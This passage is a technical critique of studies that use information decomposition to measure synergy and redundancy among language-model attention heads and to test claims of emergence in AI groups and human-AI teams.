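Redundancy is a problem for interventions too. If step 2 contains a wrong total, a model may recover by recalculating from the daily mileage in step 5, and its answer will not change even though it read both steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which removes steps one at a time, notes that a model with several routes to an answer would look as if it did not use its reasoning. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* partly deals with this by testing each step both with the earlier steps intact and with their numbers altered. Decomposition could help by suggesting which steps carry the same information and need to be changed together. A better experiment would combine the two methods by altering the steps independently, recording the model's own answers, and decomposing those answers.

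Even a reliable test of whether a model uses its written steps would not show whether its answer is correct. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between an answer's faithfulness to the written steps and its correctness, although less faithful answers tended to come with more uncertainty.

### Two attention heads, one token later

The second approach uses the model's internal activity instead of its written text. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Christoph Riedl and Fernando Rosas describe a January 2026 study that looked for synergy among a model's attention heads. Each head outputs a long list of numbers at every token. The study reduced each list to its magnitude as a vector, so each head became a single series of numbers over time. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, it did the same with experts, which are blocks of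 the network that the model switches on selectively.

It then took two heads at a time. Let X₁ and X₂ be their activity at one token and X₁′ and X₂′ their activity at the next. The quantity to divide up is

I(X₁, X₂; X₁′, X₂′)

An ordinary decomposition treats its target as a single variable, but here the target has two parts, the future states of the two heads. The time-lagged version, integrated information decomposition, therefore classifies information by both how the heads carry it now and how they will carry it later. There are four categories at each time, which combine to give 16 atoms.

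The study used only two of them. Persistent redundancy is information that each head carries on its own, both now and at the next token. If two heads always hold the same bit and it never changes, they have 1 bit of persistent redundancy. Persistent synergy is information that only the pair carries, both now and at the next token. Suppose each head holds a new random bit at every token, but whether the two bits match never changes. Neither head alone predicts anything, but the pair has 1 bit of persistent synergy.

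Averaging a head's redundancy and synergy over its partners, then comparing the two averages, places the head on a scale from redundant to synergistic. In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families, synergy was highest in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the early and late layers. Untrained networks with random weights did not show this pattern. The study compares the pattern to the human brain, where redundancy is highest in sensory and motor regions.

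Two experiments tested whether the synergistic heads matter. In the first, the researchers switched off heads one after another, either starting with the most synergistic or in random order, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Starting with the most synergistic heads changed the predictions more, and lowered performance on mathematics more, than the random order did.

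In the second experiment, Riedl and Rosas trained only part of a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Training the synergistic part improved the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, significantly more than training the redundant part or a random selection. They ran each option five times and scored each run by the best of six checkpoints. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, training the synergistic part had no advantage. Riedl and Rosas conclude that synergistic representations need reinforcement learning to "unlock" them, but one small model is limited evidence for that claim.

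The study summarises each head's activity by the length of the vector it writes, which is very coarse. If a head writes one vector for "yes" and the opposite vector for "no", the study would record the same activity for both. Analysing heads in pairs also misses any interaction that needs three heads. And since the target is the heads' own next activity, the atoms do not measure what the heads contribute to the model's answer, which only the two experiments address.

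### The minimum-mutual-information rule

Riedl and Rosas report that the study measured redundancy with the minimum-mutual-information rule:

R = min[I(A; X₁), I(A; X₂)]

The rule counts everything the less informative source provides as shared, so that source never has any unique information. If the two sources are equally informative, neither has any. This is the simpler formula that made the obstacle robot's two sensors look interchangeable, with 0.918 bits of redundancy and 0.667 bits of synergy.

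This redundancy measure is appealing because it needs only three mutual informations, which are fairly easy to estimate for continuous data. Riedl and Rosas call it canonical for Gaussian variables and elsewhere describe it as an upper bound on redundancy. The upper bound follows from the Williams and Beer axioms, but it fails for measures that break them. For example, Finn and Lizier's measure gives the lock more redundancy than the information either input provides.

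Synergy equals redundancy minus co-information, so a measure that assigns the largest permitted redundancy also assigns the largest permitted synergy. In an ordinary decomposition, synergy minus redundancy is the same for every measure. Ranking heads by this difference does not remove the effect of the measure here, because the ranking uses time-lagged atoms. The difference between those atoms contains six ordinary redundancies, each of which depends on the measure.

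Two heads that have nothing to do with each other show how much this can matter. Each holds its own random bit and keeps it at the next token. There are 2 bits in total, one per head, and no interaction. The time-lagged rule takes the smallest mutual information between any group listed for the present and any group listed for the future. In the sum for persistent synergy, all the terms cancel except two: the redundancy of the two future heads about the present pair, and that of the two present heads about the future pair. Both are the two-bit copy. The rule gives 1 bit to each, so these unrelated heads have 2 bits of persistent synergy. (The 16 atoms still add up to 2 bits, but only because four of them are −1.)

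A measure with the identity property would set both redundancies to zero and give no persistent synergy. Whether independent heads count as strongly synergistic or not synergistic therefore depends on the old dispute about the robot that copies its two sensors. Using Gaussian data does not remove the problem, because the agreement among measures holds for a single Gaussian target and the target here is a pair. For two independent Gaussian heads, persistent synergy is twice the smaller of the amounts of information that each head carries about its own future.

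This suggests another possible explanation for the middle layers. Heads there may do more varied work, so that each is fairly predictable from its own past and unrelated to most of the others. The rule would assign such heads high synergy even if they never combined anything. Comparing them with heads in untrained networks would not show which explanation is right, because training could produce varied, predictable heads as easily as interacting ones.

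### What the checks show

The study found this pattern in several model families and in both attention heads and experts. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, repeated the head analysis on Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models solving ten GSM8K problems, and again found the most synergistic heads in the middle layers. But they used the same rule, so their result doesn't show whether the pattern depends on that rule.

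The exact synergy profile also depends on which model components the analysis includes. When Zhang and colleagues analysed only the MLP blocks, the layers' other main component, synergy rose gradually towards the later intermediate layers. Including attention produced a sharper peak.

The effect of switching off heads is better established, because measuring the loss of accuracy requires no decomposition. In Gemma3-12B-IT, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when they first removed the heads with the highest score for synergy minus redundancy, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the lowest-scoring heads first. The score therefore identifies heads that matter, whatever it measures. However, these heads may matter because of their position rather than their synergy, since high-scoring heads cluster in the middle layers and a random order draws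 from all layers. Comparing heads from the same layer would better test whether synergy explains the effect.

Zhang and colleagues provide evidence about the middle layers without using the atoms. They gave models patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. A classifier trained to recognise the rule from one vocabulary worked best on the other when it used the changes made by middle layers. The identity of the visible word was harder to recover at about the same depth. These results support the idea that middle layers turn particular words into more general relations, but they don't show whether persistent synergy between pairs of heads is a good measure of that process.

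### Synergy as a test for emergence

Riedl and Rosas want to give such results a common vocabulary. Researchers often say that a model, a team of models or a person working with a model shows emergence, meaning roughly that the whole does more than its parts, but they rarely say what evidence would count against the claim. Riedl and Rosas propose that behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. Unlike a sudden jump in a benchmark score, this criterion would not depend on how the benchmark awards points.

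It depends on how one measures synergy. The table applies four measures to the small agents, with all values in bits. The last column is the co-information with its sign reversed.

| Agent | Minimum rule | I_min | BROJA | Shared exclusions | Whole minus sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.415 | 1 |
| Lock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| XOR vehicle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.415 | 0 |
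| Copying robot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.415 | 0 |
| Obstacle robot | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.138 | −0.252 |
| Two advisers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the bottom three agents, whether the behaviour can count as emergent depends on the measure. A robot that only reports two independent sensors counts as emergent under three of the four measures, so a claim of emergence is not falsifiable until it specifies which measure it uses.

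Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the measures disagree and write that none is universally preferable. They ask researchers to report a second measure from a different family, "able to disagree with the first". This is good advice, but researchers need to choose the second measure carefully. Riedl and Rosas cite a study of groups of language models that used both the minimum rule and I_min. These two measures agree on the copying robot, so comparing them cannot reveal the error most likely to matter. Riedl and Rosas's list of test cases includes UNQ, on which the minimum rule and BROJA disagree.

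This could go wrong in the group study, in which ten models each proposed a number and the numbers had to add up to a hidden total. The group's only feedback was "too high" or "too low". One test for emergence took two models' current guesses as sources and both of their next guesses as the target. Under either measure, two models that ignored the others and followed their own habits would pass this test, because the target would be a copy of two independent sources. The study compared its results with several null models, including one for such habits, which reduces this concern.

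Its other test is more robust because it requires no redundancy measure. It checks whether the group's error predicts its own future better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up, which is a version of the last column in the table. If the result is positive, synergy must be positive under any measure with non-negative atoms. The groups passed this test too. A result of zero or below, like the XOR vehicle's, is inconclusive.

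Passing the tests in the table is also fairly weak evidence of emergence, since the lock passes all of them and few people would call it emergent. "Only if" makes synergy a necessary condition, which is more defensible, but Riedl and Rosas sometimes treat positive synergy as sufficient. Positive synergy doesn't imply success either. In the group study, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted performance, but their interaction did. The models seemed to need both a shared goal and different roles to perform well.

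For people working with an AI system, Riedl and Rosas try to avoid choosing a measure by looking for situations in which the atoms other than synergy must be close to zero. Users did better with the AI than alone, even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself. Riedl and Rosas argue that on these questions the AI alone provides almost no information about the outcome, so its unique information and any redundancy must be negligible, and much of the improvement must be synergy.

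The strategy is sound, and it is why every non-negative measure agrees on the XOR agent, but the step from test scores to bits is weak. If the source is whether the AI can answer a question alone, it has the same value for all these questions, and a constant cannot contribute to synergy. If the source is what the AI wrote to the user, the AI's failure to answer alone does not show that its messages carry no information about whether the user will succeed. The improvement is good evidence that people can benefit from an AI system that would fail by itself, but measuring synergy would require recording the messages and decomposing the outcomes.
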